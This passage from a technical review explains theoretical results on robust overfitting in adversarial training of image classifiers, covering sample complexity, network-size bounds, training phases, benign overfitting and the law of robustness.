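| 2 | 2.8 | 99.9% | 83% |
| 5 | 1.9 | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

With one training example, the signal adds about 3,072 to the correct class's score on a new image, and the attack subtracts about 3,005. Most of each weight is noise. On clean images this noise largely cancels across the 3,072 values, but under attack it adds up, because the attack chooses the sign of each change based on the sign of the weight.

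About $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy at budgets between $d^{-1/4}/4$ and 1/4. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can succeed with many fewer. If θ* is random and there are fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error is almost one half. Both example counts omit constant factors.

The factor contains ε² as well as √d. For a CIFAR-sized input, √d is about 55, which alone would turn 50,000 images into 2.8 million, but in the example above $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ is only 3.5, close to the five examples that were enough. The lower bound is weaker still. At a budget of 0.25, it is 0.43 times an unspecified constant, so it rules out learning from a single example only if that constant is above 2.3.

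The model's budget is relative to a class signal of about 1 per value, so it isn't in pixel units either. A budget of 8/255, inserted directly, would fall just below $d^{-1/4}/4 \approx 0.034$, and one example would then be enough. The theorem is good evidence that the need for data can grow with the dimension, but it doesn't predict how many images CIFAR-10 requires.

The amount of extra data needed also depends on the kind of input. In a second model, every value is +1 or −1 and matches the class's pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, but the number needed for a robust linear classifier grows almost in proportion to $d$. A classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 doesn't need these extra examples, because an attack smaller than 1 can't change the rounded values. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding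 step greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on them. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with fewer training examples than robust accuracy did.

The additional examples don't all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into ordinary classification error, which depends on labels, and a term for predictions that change under attack, which doesn't. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) finds that in the Gaussian model, on the order of √d unlabelled examples can close the gap between clean and robust error. However, according to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), more data can raise or lower the clean accuracy of a robust model, or produce double descent.

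### How large the network must be

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, compare the network size needed for robustness on the training set with the size needed on new data. They assume two classes that lie further apart than the attack can reach. For $N$ training examples of dimension $d$, a ReLU network with about $Nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can classify the whole training set correctly under attack. Some training sets require at least about $\sqrt{Nd}$ parameters.

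For CIFAR-10, these figures are 154 million and 12,400. Real networks fall between them, since a WRN-28-10 with 36 million parameters can fit nearly all the attacked training images. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) shows that for extremely small perturbations, robust memorization needs no more parameters than ordinary memorization, about $\sqrt N$ up to logarithmic factors. At CIFAR-10's size, this result requires a perturbation smaller than a ten-millionth of the distance between the classes.

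Robustness on new data can be vastly more expensive, even if a linear classifier separates the clean classes perfectly. The proof builds a difficult dataset:

1. Place a grid of points on the surface where the last input value is 1/2, with the points further apart than the attack can bridge.
2. Assign each point to either class, in any pattern.
3. Move the points of one class very slightly above the surface and those of the other class very slightly below it.

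A linear classifier can classify every clean point correctly using only the last value. But the attack can push any point back onto the surface, which erases that information, so a robust classifier has to determine each point's class from its position on the grid. With three input values and a 4 by 4 grid, there are 16 points and 65,536 ways to assign the classes. A network with a given number of parameters can produce only a limited number of these assignments. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$, and so does the network size needed for the hardest assignment.

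The lower bound is of order $(2\epsilon)^{-(d-1)/6}$, where $2\epsilon$ is the distance between the classes. If we ignore the constant and use 0.212, the smallest distance Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the bound would be about $10^{345}$ parameters.

Such a number tells us little about photographs, because their classes don't follow an arbitrary pattern on a grid. The proof sketch also uses an error rate of 10%, so even on this dataset it rules out only robust accuracies above about 90%. The best CIFAR-10 networks have robust accuracies well below that.

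If the data lies on a $k$-dimensional surface, Li, Jin and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that are roughly exponential in $k$ instead of $d$. With the earlier estimate of 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and the same distance between classes, the lower bound is trivial because it falls below one parameter. These bounds also assume that the attack stays on the surface, which PGD doesn't do.

### A clean classifier with local corrections

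If a robust classifier is so expensive, training may settle for something cheaper. Li and Li describe a classifier that is accurate on clean data and robust on the training set, but not on new data. They start with a clean classifier $f_{\text{clean}}$ that attacks can easily fool, and overrule it within the perturbation budget δ of each training example:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } \|x-x_i\|\le\delta \text{ for some training example } x_i\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

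A one-dimensional version shows the effect. Clean inputs are whole numbers, where odd numbers are dogs (D) and even numbers are cats (C). The attack can move an input by up to 0.4. Each letter below covers 0.1 on the number line, and brackets mark the attack's range around each input. Only the cat at 2 is in the training set.

```
Attack range      [---1---] [---2---] [---3---] [---4---]
Correct class     DDDDDDDDD CCCCCCCCC DDDDDDDDD CCCCCCCCC
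Clean classifier  DDDDDDCCCCCCCCCCDDDDDDDDDDCCCCCCCCCCDDD
With correction   DDDDDDCCCCCCCCCCCCCDDDDDDDCCCCCCCCCCDDD
```

The clean classifier gets all four numbers right, but its boundaries are just to the right of them, so slightly increasing any of the numbers changes its predicted class. The correction assigns the right class to the whole attack range around 2. This raises robust training accuracy to 100% and keeps clean accuracy at 100%, but the inputs at 1, 3 and 4 are as vulnerable as before because the attack ranges don't overlap.

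Li and Li prove that a ReLU network can approximate this classifier with about $Nd$ more parameters than the clean one. The network computes the distance to each training example and uses two extra units to switch the correction on or off. A fully robust classifier can need exponentially many parameters, so they suggest that adversarial training ends up with the corrected one. However, they compare a size that always suffices for the corrected classifier with a worst case for the fully robust one, and they don't show that gradient descent finds the corrected classifier.

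In their experiments, networks had to be wide enough to fit attacked images. On CIFAR-10, making a 34-layer Wide ResNet ten times as wide raised robust training accuracy from 64.19% to 99.57%. On MNIST, small networks adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3 assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks learned well when trained without attacks.

### Three phases of training

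To study what gradient descent does, Li and Li use patch data much like Lee and Chung's, with a signal of strength α whose sign gives the class. The network has two layers, and its activation raises positive values to a power $q$. The budget is almost as large as the signal, so an attack can leave at most about $1/\sqrt d$ of it, where $d$ is now the size of one patch. During training, the attack can change only the signal patch. Learning then has three phases:

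1. The network learns the signal until it is strong enough to classify clean examples.
2. Learning of the signal nearly stops. Clean examples have a low loss by now, and attacked ones contain too little signal to learn from.
3. The network memorizes the noise in each training example until the noise alone is enough to classify the attacked version.

The second phase is especially pronounced because the activation raises its input to the power $q$. Suppose $q$ is 3 and the signal gives a clean example a score of 1, so the loss is 0.31. If the attack leaves 5% of the signal, the score falls to 0.05³, or 0.000125, and the loss rises to 0.69, the same as for a random guess. The attack doesn't change the noise patches, so the network can lower this loss more easily by using them.

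At the end of training, clean test error and robust training error are close to zero, while robust test error is at least about one half. In a simulation with 20 training examples, robust accuracy was 100% on the training set but 17.5% on new data, where clean accuracy was 98.5%. But the simulation used an attack budget of 10 for a signal of strength 10, whereas the theorem requires a slightly smaller budget. An attack that large can erase the signal from both classes, so no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust accuracy. The simulation therefore confirms that the network memorizes noise, but not that memorization causes it to fail on new data.

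### A persistent gap or a fall from a peak

None of these results explains why robust test accuracy falls during training, when the images, the network and the budget stay the same. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% in Rice and colleagues' main run, so 50,000 images and 36 million parameters are enough to reach that level. A shortage of either could explain why the peak isn't higher. Li, Jin and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power, not the training algorithms, causes the drop in robust test accuracy. Their explanation can hold only for the gap between training and test accuracy.

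The fall in robust test accuracy could still depend on a shortage of data, as the experiments with generated images suggest. When there are too few examples to identify a robust classifier, the network can keep lowering its training loss by memorizing them. The sample-size theorem does not explain when this happens or why the network improves first.

Li and Li's phases come closer because they describe a change over time. In the third phase, the network keeps the signal it has learned, so any loss of robustness would have to come from the memorized noise, as in Lee and Chung's model. However, Li and Li's theorem gives robust test error only at the end of training. If that error was already near one half before the third phase, robust accuracy had no peak to decline from. Tracking robust test accuracy through all three phases, with a perturbation budget clearly below the signal strength, would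 be a simple way to check whether it rises and then falls.

### When overfitting is benign

Memorizing the training set under attack doesn't always do harm. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, study two-layer networks on data similar to the Gaussian model, with a signal μ and up to a fraction β of the labels flipped. Adversarial training reaches zero robust training error, so it fits the flipped labels too. Even so, if the l-2 budget $a$ satisfies

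$$\frac{a}{\|\mu\|}\le\frac1C\sqrt{\frac{n\|\mu\|^2}{d}}$$

for a constant $C$, robust test error exceeds β by at most a term that shrinks exponentially as the signal grows. No classifier can be expected to do better than β on labels this noisy. The allowed budget increases with the signal and the number of examples $n$, and decreases with the dimension. Once the budget reaches the length of the signal, every classifier has a robust error of at least one half.

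This theorem's bound holds at every step after a certain point, however long training continues, so it rules out a large late fall in robust accuracy. Wang, Zhang and Arora see no conflict between this result and robust overfitting on real images, because experiments also find little robust overfitting at small perturbation budgets.

The theorem requires the dimension $d$ to be at least $n^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms, so inputs with 3,072 values allow only about 55 training examples. This condition may be stricter than necessary, because in simulations with 100 examples, 1,000 dimensions and 10% of labels flipped, robust test error still converged to 10%. The error was higher with a weaker signal, a higher dimension or a larger perturbation budget, as the theorem predicts.

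*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a simplified vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention to weight them. One patch is signal and the rest are noise. Let $s$ be the ratio of the signal's length to the typical length of a noise patch, $N$ the number of training examples, $h$ the internal dimension of the attention layer, and $e$ the target training loss. The budget τ applies to each patch.

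| Budget | Condition on the data | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about ‖μ‖ / log *h* | *N s*² at least of order 1 | Attention learns to find the signal, much as in training without attacks |
| From there to about ‖μ‖ | *N s*² at least of order 1/*e* | Attention stays uniform and the network acts like a linear model |
| ‖μ‖ or more | None | Robust test error is at least 25% for any classifier |

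In the first two cases, robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\big(-C\,d\,s^2\,(1-\tau/\|\mu\|)^2\big)$$

If $C\,d\,s^2$ is 10, this is 0.005% without an attack, 8% when the budget is half the signal's length, and 67% when the budget is 80% of that length. Overfitting therefore stops being provably benign well before the budget reaches the signal's length.

The labels in this model are always correct, so the result is weaker than the one for two-layer networks, which also fit wrong labels. It also requires an even higher dimension, at least of order $N^4/e^4$. Zhang, Ding and colleagues ran simulations with up to 22 examples and 1,024 dimensions, far fewer dimensions than the result requires, and still found good robust accuracy when $N s^2$ was large enough.

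The size of the attack budget relative to the signal largely explains why these theorems differ from Li and Li's. Li and Li let the attack remove nearly the whole signal, which leaves the network with noise to memorize. In the proofs of benign overfitting, every attacked example retains enough signal for the network to keep using it. Real datasets probably contain both kinds of example, because the same budget can leave one photograph easy to recognize and make another ambiguous. That would fit the experiments in which removing hard examples prevented robust overfitting, though none of these models includes such a mixture.

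### The law of robustness

Another group of results concerns how smooth a network of a given size can be once it has fitted noisy data. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, as Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, states it, applies to $n$ examples with $d$ input values and a network with $p$ parameters. If the network's squared training error is below the noise level by $\eta$, then up to logarithmic factors its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

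$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A network with about as many parameters as examples can fit the data, but only with a function that changes sharply. For $n$ examples of dimension $d$, keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about $nd$ parameters, or 154 million for CIFAR-10. With $p$ parameters, the constant is at least roughly $\sqrt{nd/p}$, which is 3.7 for a ResNet-18 and 2.1 for a WRN-28-10. Because of the square root, making a network moderately wider lowers this bound only modestly.

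The law requires weights of limited size and data on which smooth functions stay close to their averages, as they do on Gaussian data. Work in 2026 has relaxed both conditions. Shmalo proves the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size. Such a network is piecewise linear, and at a typical point on one unit's kink, no other unit bends. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can change slope there by at most $2L$, which limits each unit's effect however large its weights are. This fails with three layers, and Bubeck and Sellke constructed networks with unlimited weights that break the law. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to data with heavier tails, to several outputs and to examples that depend on one another.

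The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of robustness for classifiers, because dividing all the logits by 10 makes it ten times smaller without changing any predictions. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove that a classifier that fits noisy data with about $n$ parameters has an average distance of at most order $1/\sqrt d$, and that a large distance again requires about $nd$ parameters. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances and better test accuracy. However, the average can be large even when many images lie close to the boundary, so it doesn't determine robust accuracy at a given perturbation budget.

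Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust test error. *Does Order Matter* derives a link for arbitrary data distributions, in which the Lipschitz constant must grow at least like $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10 this factor is 1.004, so the bound is hardly larger for 50,000 images than for one. A second version of the bound includes the perturbation budget, but it applies only if $\eta$ exceeds $2C_d\,n^{-1/d}$ for some constant $C_d$. Since $\eta$ is below 1 and $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996, $C_d$ would have to be smaller than about one half.

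The law itself may have more to do with when robust overfitting happens. The number of parameters doesn't change during training, but $\eta$ does. Early on, the training error is above the noise level and the law sets no limit. Once the network starts to fit the noise, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant rises as the training error falls, so a smooth network could be forced to become less smooth late in training.

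Even then, two gaps remain. Robust overfitting depends on the perturbation budget, but the law doesn't. This gap closes if larger budgets make the labels noisier, as Dong, Liu and Shang argue they do. Liu and colleagues' training runs on easy images also suggest that a less smooth network isn't always less robust.
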